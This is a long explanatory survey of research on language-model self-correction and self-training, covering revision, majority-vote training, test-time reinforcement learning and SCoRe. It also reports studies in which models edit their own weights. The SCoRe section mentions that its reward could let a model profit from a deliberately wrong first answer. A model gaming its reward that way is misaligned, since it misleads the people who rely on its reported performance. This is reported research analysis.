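A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its correction rate when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that corrects 60% of the user's errors but only 21% of the identical errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. Tsui tested models on simple questions, grade-school mathematics with inserted reasoning errors, and harder problems with real mistakes from language models. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not write out long reasoning before answering, and was 41.4% for the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.

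Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. Tsui's explanation is that ordinary training data consists mostly of polished answers without corrections. The typical example in several common datasets contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on". Datasets written by reasoning models contain many such words, and reasoning models showed little or no blind spot. "Wait" often begins a correction in such text, so adding it makes the model more likely to write one.

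This is strong evidence that non-reasoning models can ignore errors they are able to fix, but weaker evidence of how often they do so in practice. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest. Every problem in the benchmark also contains an error, so the results don't rule out that "Wait" does harm when a model adds it to a correct answer, as the review prompts of 2023 did.

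Small models can struggle to explain an error even when given the right answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights their own wrong solutions and the correct answers. Each model had to write itself a hint that did not reveal the answer, then retry the question. Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 points, even though the models retried only questions they had got wrong. Gains were smaller when hints were longer, and many of the longer hints repeated themselves or drifted into unrelated statements. The models had at most 2,048 tokens, so the result may not carry over to larger models with more room to reason.

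### The pull of a wrong draft

A model that spots an error in a draft may still be influenced by it in the next attempt. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles. They chose problems that strong open models solved only some of the time. Each model attempted a problem from scratch, and then again with a wrong draft in its prompt. The researchers asked it to check the draft step by step, judge whether it was correct and write a correct solution.

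A wrong draft typically lowered scores by 10 to 20 percentage points. On hard problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the score of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, fell from 51.9% to 17.5%. GPT-5's score barely changed on the same problems, from 88.8% to 88.1%, but it fell about six points on two other competitions. The AIME 2024 set had only ten problems, with 16 attempts at each, but GPT-OSS-20B's scores fell sharply on all eight tasks.

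To study the draft's effect, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. With 1, 5, 5 and 5, an obvious start is 5 × 5 − 1, which makes 24 but leaves a 5 unused. A player who sticks with that idea will not find the solution, 5 × (5 − 1 ÷ 5).

Any such expression can be drawn as a tree, with numbers at the ends of the branches and operations where the branches join. The distance between two trees is the fewest insertions, deletions and label changes needed to turn one into the other. New solutions were closer to the wrong draft when the model had read it than when it had started from scratch, so the models were reusing some of the draft's structure even when they did not copy its answer.

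Telling the model that the draft was wrong did not solve the problem. When another version of the prompt repeatedly labelled the draft as incorrect and warned against copying its answer, GPT-OSS-20B still scored 17.5% on AIME 2024. The larger GPT-OSS-120B scored lower with the label (25.0%) than without it (43.8%). The label helped other models. On one multiple-choice test, several scored higher than they had from scratch, perhaps because the label ruled out an option.

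The model's own judgment of the draft had similarly uneven effects. When GPT-OSS-20B correctly judged the AIME 2024 draft to be wrong, it went on to solve the problem in 28.5% of attempts, still far below its score without a draft. Nemotron-32B, an open model from Nvidia, scored 93.3% in the same case, against 83.8% from scratch. These figures overstate both models' performance because they exclude every attempt in which the model misjudged the draft. Even so, they show that some models can benefit from a mistake they have identified, while others still give answers close to it.

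Repeated revision can make answers worse. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own solutions, its accuracy gradually fell, while the accuracy of a majority vote over independent attempts rose. Reading an earlier answer is not harmful in itself, since a correct draft usually improved the next attempt. The risk is greatest on problems where the model's first attempt is often wrong, which are also the problems where people most want revision to help.

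### Accurate feedback that the model cannot use

Even complete and correct criticism does not guarantee a better draft. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, a program checked each draft against fixed rules and reported every violation. One task was to write a text that had an exact number of words and kept certain phrases. If a draft was 12 words too long, the report gave its length, the target and the number of words to delete. The models could revise up to eight times, and the process stopped once a draft satisfied every rule.

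Average success rates across three kinds of task ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Size alone did not explain the differences, since Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 75.8% of cases and the much larger Qwen3 32B in 56.0%. Better first drafts did not explain them either. On exact-length tasks, Llama led three other open models by 42.5 to 77.1 points even when each pair began with the same text.

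Many models made edits of the wrong size. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged when told to cut up to 10 words or add up to 20. Other models added too few words or cut too many. Depending on the kind of task, 79% to 90% of failed runs contained a draft identical to an earlier one. Runs that had repeated a draft by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed later.

The earlier conversation contributed to this repetition, but removing it was not enough. When Llama 3.1 8B had begun to repeat itself in runs on the exact-length task, the researchers removed the history except for the task, the latest draft and its report. The share of runs that produced a new draft at the next step rose by 42.2 points, but final success rose by only 10.8 points, to 21.7%. For GLM-4 9B, the share producing a new draft rose by 49.2 points and final success by 5.0 points. In other combinations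 of model and task, removing the history made repetition more common.

The process stopped at the first success, so a model could not spoil a text that had already succeeded. These failures therefore limit the gains from revision but do not cause losses. They matter less for the best models, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both averaged at least 99%. However, the tasks are narrow, and few real instructions are as exact as a word count.

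### What reduces the harm

The simplest way to keep a bad draft from affecting the next answer is to leave it out of the prompt. A model can solve the problem several times in separate conversations, and a majority vote or a checker can then select an answer. This takes about as much compute as several rounds of revision, and no attempt can copy a mistake from another. However, the model also loses whatever was useful in the draft, which matters when a long document or program has only one faulty part.

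A less drastic approach is to direct the model back to the task. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) propose Self-Thought, in which the model starts by restating the problem in general terms rather than criticising its draft. It lists the known values, the rules and the form of the answer, then solves the problem again using this summary and the draft. They compared Self-Thought with Self-Refine on the Game of 24.

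| Model and method | Before | Fixed | Spoiled | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Self-Refine | 84.7 | 5.1 | 37.8 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Self-Thought | 84.7 | 12.2 | 11.2 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, Self-Refine | 38.8 | 11.2 | 24.5 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, Self-Thought | 38.8 | 51.0 | 2.0 | 87.8 |

Restating the problem prevented most of the damage, but DeepSeek-R1 still made nearly as many correct answers wrong as it fixed. Some of the losses may come from badly formatted answers rather than bad reasoning. Another method in the same comparison lowered o3-mini's score from 86.7% to exactly 0, which is hard to explain by faulty arithmetic alone. Rahmani and colleagues report that, across all five tasks, DeepSeek-R1's average score rose from 69% to 72% with Self-Thought and fell to 61% with Self-Refine.

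When the draft has to stay, a model can clean it up before using it. Cheng and colleagues asked models to write a general plan without seeing the draft, and then to keep only the draft's correct and useful steps. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-OSS-20B scored 47.0% from scratch, 16.9% with a wrong draft and 43.7% with the filtered draft. Rewriting the whole draft first raised the score only to 33.3%, probably because the rewritten version kept some of the original mistakes. Both approaches at least doubled the computation needed to answer, and neither restored the full score in every case. Fine-tuning the model to start again after rejecting a draft also helped, but made it worse at using correct drafts.

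The remaining option is to keep the first answer unless a check finds a fault. *CyberCorrect* (2026) treats revision as a control system, like a thermostat, and argues that revision needs a rule for when to stop and a way to return to an earlier answer. The check must also be reliable. Some methods for correcting code have a model write tests, and a faulty test can reject a correct program. According to *ExeCRE* (2026), two such methods wrongly flagged many correct programs, and one of them ended up with code less accurate than the unrevised code. ExeCRE scores the reliability of the reference programs that produce its tests and discards tests from any program that scores below 0.95. It raised far fewer false alarms, and accuracy did not dip in the early rounds.

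A check does not have to be perfect to be useful. Suppose that one had flagged 60% of Haiku's wrong answers on BBEH and 10% of its right ones, and that Haiku had revised only those. If the flagged answers were otherwise typical, it would have kept 60% of its repairs and suffered only 10% of its losses:

$$35.0 + 0.6 \times 12.75 - 0.1 \times 13.25 \approx 41.3$$

The same revisions that cost Haiku half a point would then have gained it more than six.

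## What does a model gain from training on its own answers?

Voting and revision take extra computation every time someone asks a question. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers moves most of that computation into training.

### The common loop

Each round involves sampling the model's answers to practice questions, selecting some of them and fine-tuning the model on those. Yang and colleagues call these steps data acquisition, data selection and model optimisation. The fine-tuned model can then generate the answers for the next round.

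Suppose the model samples answers $y_1, \dots, y_m$ to question $x$, and let $w_{x,j}$ be 1 if the rule keeps answer $y_j$ and 0 if it discards it. Training then minimises

$$-\sum_x \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_{x,j} \log \pi(y_j \mid x)$$

where $\pi(y_j \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives that answer. The methods differ mainly in how they set $w$. They may use an answer key, unit tests or a vote among the samples.

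If a developer sampled answers from a model at temperature 1 and trained it on all of them, the weights would on average stay the same, because the answers would already occur as often as the model predicts. The model can improve only if something, such as selection, shifts the sample towards better answers.

### Selection by majority vote

For LMSI, Huang and colleagues sampled 32 worked solutions to each question from PaLM-540B at a temperature of 0.7 and kept every solution that reached the majority answer.

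Suppose a smaller vote uses eight solutions to a question that asks for Alex's age, given that Amy is 10, Jake is 8, and Alex's age is halfway between theirs. Six solutions give 9, one gives 18 because it doesn't halve the sum, and one gives 8. The vote selects 9, and all six correct solutions enter the training data.

Suppose a shop takes 20% off a 100-dollar coat and then another 20% off the reduced price, so the coat costs 64 dollars. Four solutions add the two discounts and get 60, three get 64, and one stops at 80. The vote selects 60, so LMSI trains on those four wrong solutions and discards the three right ones.

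Four of the ten solutions kept for the two questions are wrong. If LMSI kept only one solution per question, half would be wrong. Keeping every matching solution gives more weight to large majorities, which helps if large majorities are more often right, as Huang and colleagues found on the GSM8K training questions.

LMSI turns each selected solution into four training examples. Two train the model to produce the full reasoning, one with worked examples in the prompt and one with only the instruction to think step by step. The other two train it to produce just the final answer, with and without examples in the prompt. The mixture is meant to keep the model from depending on one style of prompt. The six solutions about Alex would become 24 training examples, and a question on which all 32 samples agreed would supply 128.

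### What LMSI gained

Huang and colleagues trained a model on the questions from six datasets without using the answer keys. DROP contains questions about numbers in a text, ARC and OpenBookQA are multiple-choice tests, and the task in ANLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows accuracy on test questions for a single worked solution and for a majority vote.

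| Test | Single, before | Single, after | Vote, before | Vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.5 | 73.5 | 74.4 | 82.1 |
| DROP | 70.6 | 76.2 | 78.2 | 83.0 |
| ARC (harder part) | 85.2 | 88.3 | 88.7 | 89.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 86.4 | 93.0 | 90.0 | 94.4 |
| ANLI-A2 | 58.9 | 65.3 | 64.5 | 66.5 |
| ANLI-A3 | 60.6 | 67.3 | 63.4 | 67.9 |

On GSM8K, a single solution from the trained model was almost as accurate as a vote over several solutions from the original model, so training provided most of the benefit of voting. Voting with the trained model raised accuracy further, to 82.1%, and a vote over five of its solutions was more accurate than a vote over 32 from the original.

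To see whether the gains carried over to other tasks, Huang and colleagues trained one model on questions from all six datasets and tested it on others. Accuracy rose from 68.8% to 79.2% on ANLI-A1 and from 72.0% to 81.8% on one part of MNLI, but both closely resemble the ANLI sets used in training. On the three tests that Huang and colleagues considered significantly different from the training tasks, accuracy rose less, by 3.2 points on AQUA (algebra), 2.5 on StrategyQA (common sense) and 1.0 on RTE (inference between sentences). These results are modest evidence that the training improved the model's reasoning in general.

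The model improved much more when its training data included reasoning. When Huang and colleagues trained it only on final answers, its GSM8K accuracy with a single worked solution per question rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. Training on the full mixture, which included worked solutions, raised it to 73.5%. Unlike a final answer alone, a worked solution gives the model steps it can reuse on other questions.

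Real practice questions also helped. When the model wrote its own questions from ten real ones, accuracy rose to 66.2%, a little over half of the full gain.

### Selection with an answer key

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used an answer key to train GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on its own solutions. The model writes one solution per question, and STaR keeps it only if the final answer matches the key. Each round of fine-tuning starts from the original model, which reduces overfitting to the practice questions.

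A question that the model always gets wrong would contribute no training data, so STaR gives the model the correct answer as a hint and asks it to write the reasoning. For example, when the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out of a shop, the prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct, and the model explains that groceries go there before payment. STaR then removes the hint from the training example, as if the model had found the answer unaided.

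| GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuned on correct final answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR nearly matched a GPT-3 model about 30 times larger, which scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on final answers. Both STaR and its fine-tuned baseline used human-made answer keys, so the comparison shows the value of training on the model's own reasoning, but not whether that reasoning is better training data than human-written solutions. Hints added 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA and 0.6 on GSM8K.

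Checking only the final answer can also let faulty reasoning into the training data. On a five-option question, a random guess is right about 20% of the time. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling at higher temperatures produced more correct answers with faulty reasoning, and that training on them gave worse models. The method also requires a model that can already solve some of the problems, and GPT-2 was too weak to start improving this way even on arithmetic.

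### Model-written and human-written solutions

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) directly compares a model's own solutions, generated with a method called ReST-EM, with human ones. The researchers applied the method to Google's PaLM 2 models, using competition problems from the MATH dataset and introductory programming problems from APPS. The model wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem. The researchers removed the wrong ones using an answer key or unit tests, and kept at most ten per problem so that easy problems would not dominate. They did not use hints, because in early trials hints led to many more solutions with the right answer but the wrong reasoning.

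Training on the model's solutions gave better results than training on human-written ones, but the first comparison favoured the model because it supplied several solutions per problem, while people usually supplied one. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison on about 5,000 mathematics problems, training on exactly one solution for each, written either by a person or by the model. The model's solutions still gave better results, possibly because a model learns more easily from text close to what it would write itself.

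A model sometimes gains more from another model's answers than from its own. The smaller PaLM 2-S improved more when it trained on solutions from the larger PaLM 2-L than on its own solutions, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems.

Repeating the loop helped in mathematics. PaLM 2-L scored 41.9% after three rounds and 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples. In programming, a second round lowered the test score while the score on the practice problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since the programming dataset, APPS, had 2,342 practice problems, compared with 7,500 in the mathematics dataset, MATH.

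Later work suggests that a strict check can make further rounds of training worthwhile. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) studied models that write computer games and kept only the games that passed a strict launch test in the game engine. Each round brought further gains. Eight samples per task with the strict test gave better results than 32 with a looser one.

### Revised answers as training data

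A developer can improve a reply to a harmful request, like the email to Ashley, by having the model rewrite it before training, even though the reply has no final answer to check or vote on.

Anthropic did this in the supervised stage of its method for training a harmless assistant, described in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers started with a model trained with human feedback to be helpful, but not to be harmless. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then instruct the model in writing to identify anything harmful or illegal in its reply, and it responds that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When instructed to rewrite the reply, the model advises against hacking and gives these reasons.

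Each training example pairs the original request with the rewritten reply, without the draft or the critique, so the fine-tuned model learns to give the better reply straight away.

Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles for these instructions, such as looking for unethical or toxic content, and drew one at random for each revision. They used about 183,000 requests designed to provoke harmful replies. People wrote 42,496 of these, and a model wrote the rest. The model revised its reply to each request four times, and all four revisions entered the training data. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on the original model's replies to about 135,000 ordinary requests.

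Human raters found the resulting model more harmless than one trained with human feedback for helpfulness alone, but less harmless than one trained with human feedback for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They also found it less helpful than either. This stage therefore partly replaced human labels on harmfulness, and Anthropic followed it with reinforcement learning in which a model judged pairs of answers.

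The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Many critiques were inaccurate or exaggerated, and for large models, rewriting without a critique worked almost as well. This may be because a model can recognise and remove harmful content more easily than an error in a long calculation. With each revision, the replies scored higher for harmlessness but lower for helpfulness.

### The majority answer as a reward

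*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines the earlier idea of majority voting with reinforcement learning. It trains models on a test's questions without access to the answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each question, and the most frequent final answer serves as the label. Solutions that match it receive a reward of 1, and the others receive 0. Training on 32 of the solutions then makes rewarded answers more probable and the others less probable.

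LMSI chooses its labels by voting once among the original model's answers. TTRL repeats the vote as training changes the weights, so the labels can improve as the model does. The table shows the accuracy of a single solution before and after training. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a sample of MATH problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
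|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

After training on its own answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was more accurate with a single solution than the original model was with a vote over 64 solutions. On MATH-500, its accuracy was close to that of the same model trained with the correct answers. Training on one mathematics test also raised scores on others, so the model had not merely memorised its own answers to particular questions.

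Some of the gain probably came from finishing solutions rather than from better mathematics. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, a lower share than it solved of the medium ones. It was probably failing for reasons other than difficulty, such as rambling until it reached the token limit. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged about 2,300 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged about 620 tokens, and accuracy was 71.2%.

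Zuo and colleagues also explain how training can work when the vote is often wrong. Suppose the right answer is 7, two of ten solutions say 3, and the other eight give eight different wrong answers. The vote selects 3, but the other eight solutions receive a reward of 0, so eight of the ten rewards are correct even though the vote is wrong. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, the vote was initially right on 37% of questions, while 92% of the rewards were correct.

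That 92% is less impressive than it looks, because the model solved only about 13% of the problems at first. A rule that gave every solution a reward of 0 would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. When the vote is wrong, training encourages only wrong answers, so the useful signal must come mainly from questions on which the vote is right.

Training can also reinforce a wrong answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer is rewarded and gains votes from round to round. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites documented cases of collapse.

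### Training on unfiltered answers

Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple removed the selection step almost entirely in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026). They sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, discarded empty answers and single-line stubs, and fine-tuned the model on the rest without checking whether the programs worked. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt on two editions of LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

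| Model | Version 6, before | After | Version 5, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 | 55.3 | 45.8 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 | 41.5 | 34.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 | 74.4 | 67.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 57.8 | 59.6 | 63.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.7 | 16.2 | 12.7 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 69.9 |

These gains are consistent with the principle that training on a plain sample changes nothing, because Zhang and colleagues changed how the decoder drew the sample. They adjusted the temperature and used truncation, which removes all but the most probable tokens at each step. These changes served the same purpose as a filter in other methods.

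They explain this by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", such as a variable name the program has already fixed, only one token is right. At a "fork", such as the start of a function, several choices may lead to good programs. Small errors at locks add up. If a program has 100 locks and the model picks the right token 99% of the time at each one, it gets them all right only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it gets them all right 90% of the time.

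Lowering the temperature makes errors at locks less likely, but also makes the model choose the same approach at nearly every fork. Training on truncated samples avoids this trade-off. Truncation leaves only one or a few tokens at a lock, and the model learns to give the rest almost no probability. At a fork, several good options survive truncation, and the model keeps them. The results fit this account. Changing only the temperature of the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct moved its score between 41.3% and 43.5%, far below the 55.3% it reached after training. Training also raised its chance of solving a hard problem at least once in five attempts from 31.1% to 54.1%, so its solutions had not become uniform.

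Zhang and colleagues then tried data that was nearly useless as code, sampled at a temperature of 2 without truncation. About 62% of the outputs contained no program, and many drifted into gibberish in several languages. The model trained on them still reached 48.1%, provided that the decoder used truncation at test time. Correct programs in the training data therefore cannot explain most of that gain.

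The main result may somewhat overstate the gains, because Zhang and colleagues compared sampling settings on version 6 of the benchmark itself. The gains on version 5 support the method, although they were under one point for two of the six models. The explanation also depends on features of code, so the method may not work as well in other domains. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) found that training on unfiltered outputs can make a model worse, and that filtering them through the model's own checks brought gains in several domains. Unfiltered training is easy to try on code, but it can't replace filtering in general.

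### Editing weights without gradients

In all these methods, an optimiser changes the weights using a gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight. In two papers from November 2026, the model wrote the weight changes itself.

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave Qwen3.5-27B a programming session with access to its own weights. The model could read its graded answers to practice problems, examine its internal activity and test its edits, but the session blocked gradients and optimisers. In one session it noticed that most of its answers ran out of tokens, while nearly all of those it finished were correct. It compared its activity on finished and unfinished answers and found a direction $u$ that separated them. It then weakened that direction by 5% in two weight matrices of one layer:

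$$W_{\text{new}} = W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W$$

This raised accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 58.3%. An edit from a later series of sessions changed a single setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type and reached 63.8%, a gain of 6.6 points. It too reduced the number of answers that ran out of tokens, so the model had probably become better at finishing its reasoning rather than learned new mathematics.

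In that series the model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions and submitted one in the other three. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. Among the smaller models, the 2-billion-weight version made no edit, the 4-billion version withdrew its harmful edits, and the 9-billion version submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

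*Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) built each edit on the last. In each of five rounds, Qwen3.8-27B wrote eight candidate edits, and the best became part of the model if it raised accuracy on 500 hidden problems. Accuracy on those problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%, with no gain in the fifth round. On 500 separate test problems, it rose from 76.30% to 77.75%. The smaller test gain is the fairer estimate, because choosing the best of eight candidates favours edits that happen to suit the hidden problems.

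In both systems, the model wrote the changes to its weights, but people supplied the answers used to check whether a change had helped. Fan and colleagues scored practice answers against reference answers. In the sessions that produced the largest gain, their software also tried each edit on problems set aside for testing before the model decided whether to submit it. Zhang and Li used an answer key to decide which edits to keep.

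## Can a model be trained to correct itself?

Without special training, models that revise their answers often spoil about as many as they fix. Fine-tuning on good answers does not address this directly, because it teaches the model to write solutions rather than correct faulty ones. Developers can instead train the model to revise by showing it its own earlier attempt and rewarding a better one. This works best in mathematics and programming, where developers can use an answer key or a set of tests to distinguish a repair from a new mistake. Most of these methods use such checks only in training, so the finished model must judge for itself whether its first answer was wrong.

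### Why copying corrections is not enough

The obvious way to train a model to correct itself is to collect wrong answers, pair each with a corrected one and fine-tune the model on the pairs. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash with problems from MATH. One dataset held transcripts in which the model had successfully revised a wrong answer. Another paired wrong answers with right ones written separately. They also made a version of each dataset with added examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model not to change correct answers. The figures are percentages of all test problems.

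| Training data | First answer | Fixed | Spoiled | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.6 | 4.6 | 15.8 | 41.4 |
| Successful revisions | 55.4 | 5.4 | 19.6 | 41.2 |
| Successful revisions, plus right answers kept | 53.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 54.0 |
| Matched pairs | 52.4 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 54.2 |
| Matched pairs, plus right answers kept | 55.0 | 0 | 0 | 55.0 |

A model trained only on successful revisions, with no examples of drafts that needed no change, changed more correct answers to wrong ones than before. When drafts that were already correct were added to the matched pairs, the model stopped making correct answers wrong, but it didn't fix any wrong answers either.

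Kumar and colleagues found two causes. The first is distribution shift. The pairs contain mistakes the model made before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changes which mistakes it makes. As training went on, the model got better at correcting the original model's first answers and worse at correcting its own new ones. The second is what they call behaviour collapse, in which the model writes the best first answer it can and then repeats it with few or no edits.

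### SCoRe: rewarding the repair

Reinforcement learning deals with distribution shift because the model practises on the mistakes it currently makes, but it does not prevent collapse. A model can still earn full reward on the training problems by answering correctly on the first attempt and changing nothing on the second. When Kumar and colleagues ran ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts, both attempts improved but the gap between them did not grow.

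Their method, SCoRe, adds two safeguards. The model gives a first answer $y_1$ to problem $x$. A fixed instruction then tells it that there might be an error and asks it to correct the error, if any, and rewrite the solution as $y_2$. An answer key gives each answer a reward $r$ of 1 or 0. The first stage of training maximises

$$r(y_2) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_1 \mid x)}$$

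Only the second answer earns a reward, and a strong penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would give. The model therefore has to raise its reward by learning to make helpful changes to its first answer, rather than by getting the problem right straight away.

The second stage trains both answers together and adds a bonus for progress. Leaving out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, it maximises

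$$r(y_1) + r(y_2) + \alpha\,\big(r(y_2) - r(y_1)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is ideally larger than 1. With $\alpha = 2$, a repair earns 3 points, two right answers earn 2, two wrong answers earn 0 and a spoiled answer costs 1. These numbers also expose a risk. Since a repair earns more than being right twice, a model could profit from a deliberately wrong first answer.

The results show little sign of that. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH. They trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, and then tested it on HumanEval.

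| Test and training | First answer | Fixed | Spoiled | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, original model | 52.6 | 4.6 | 15.8 | 41.4 |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 64.4 |
| HumanEval, original model | 53.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 56.7 |
| HumanEval, matched pairs | 56.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 54.3 |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4 | 15.2 | 3.0 | 64.6 |

In one MATH problem, the model had to find a remainder after division by 7. It correctly reached 4 × 6 × 8 = 192, but gave the remainder as 1. On the second attempt, it replaced the 8 with 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7, before multiplying, and got the right answer, 3.

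On MATH, revision lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points but raised the trained model's by 4.4. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. On HumanEval, by contrast, the share of fixed answers nearly doubled. The HumanEval results also show the effect of distribution shift. The model trained on matched pairs repaired programs written by another model, PaLM 2, almost as well as SCoRe did (59.8% against 60.6%), but did more harm than good when it revised its own.

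Removing either safeguard reduced the gain from revision on MATH, from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus, although each difference is only about ten problems in a test of 500. Training on single answers alone produced the highest first-answer accuracy, 61.8%, but revision then lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. When the SCoRe model generated 32 answers per problem, a majority vote over independent solutions added 7.4 points, while 16 solutions followed by one revision of each added 10.5. The researchers trained the model for only one round of correction, so these results may not extend to later rounds.

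### RISE: several attempts in a row

A few months earlier, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive Introspection*, had trained models to revise their answers over several turns. In their method, RISE, the model makes a series of attempts at a problem. For each attempt, either a stronger model supplies a better answer, or the researchers sample 16 answers from the model itself and use an answer key to pick the best. They then fine-tune the model to produce the better answer after seeing its earlier attempts, giving more weight to answers with higher rewards. The updated model makes new attempts for the next round, which reduces distribution shift.

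At test time, the model answers five times in a row, and the majority answer is final. The fair comparison is with a majority vote over five independent answers from the same trained model, as in this table for GSM8K.

| Model | Source of better answers | First answer | Vote, five independent | Vote, five in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stronger model | 37.3 | 51.0 | 55.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Stronger model | 35.3 | 50.6 | 59.2 |
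| Mistral 7B | Itself | 36.8 | 44.4 | 39.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Itself | 65.6 | 80.7 | 73.8 |

Revising answers in sequence helped more than making independent attempts when the model had a stronger teacher, but less when it taught itself. The self-taught Llama 3 8B improved greatly, but mostly in its first answer, whose accuracy rose from 45.3% to 65.6%. Five turns added 7.2 points before training and 8.2 afterwards. Qu and colleagues ran only one round of the self-taught version because they lacked computing power, and they expected it to need many more.

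### RefineRL: doubting a program that passes its tests

Contestants in competitive programming get only partial feedback, because they see a few public tests but their programs must also pass private ones. Many programs that pass the public tests fail the private ones. *RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Skeptical-Agent, a system that runs each program on the public tests. If a test fails, the model receives the input, the expected output and what its program did. If all tests pass, the model must still re-check the program for mistakes, slow steps and answers copied from the public examples. After four failures in a row, the agent starts over so that the model isn't stuck with a bad draft. It stops after eight passes in a row or 16 attempts.

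To train models for this loop, Fu and colleagues used about 4,500 problems, plus about 4,200 prompts containing the model's own earlier programs with feedback. A program that passes the first $k$ of $n$ tests before failing one receives a reward of $(k/n)^2$, so passing five of ten gives 0.25 and passing nine gives 0.81. This partial credit lets the model learn from problems it cannot yet solve, and it mattered a great deal. When the model was rewarded only for passing every test, its single-attempt score on version 6 of LiveCodeBench was 55.4%, almost the same as before training.

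The next table gives the percentage of LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen3-4B-2507, a small reasoning model, solved in one attempt and with the agent. Standard training used the same problems and reward but no earlier programs.

| Training | Version 5, one attempt | With agent | Version 6, one attempt | With agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 62.1 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 67.0 | 72.9 | 58.0 | 63.8 |
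| RefineRL | 70.4 | 76.0 | 61.6 | 67.8 |

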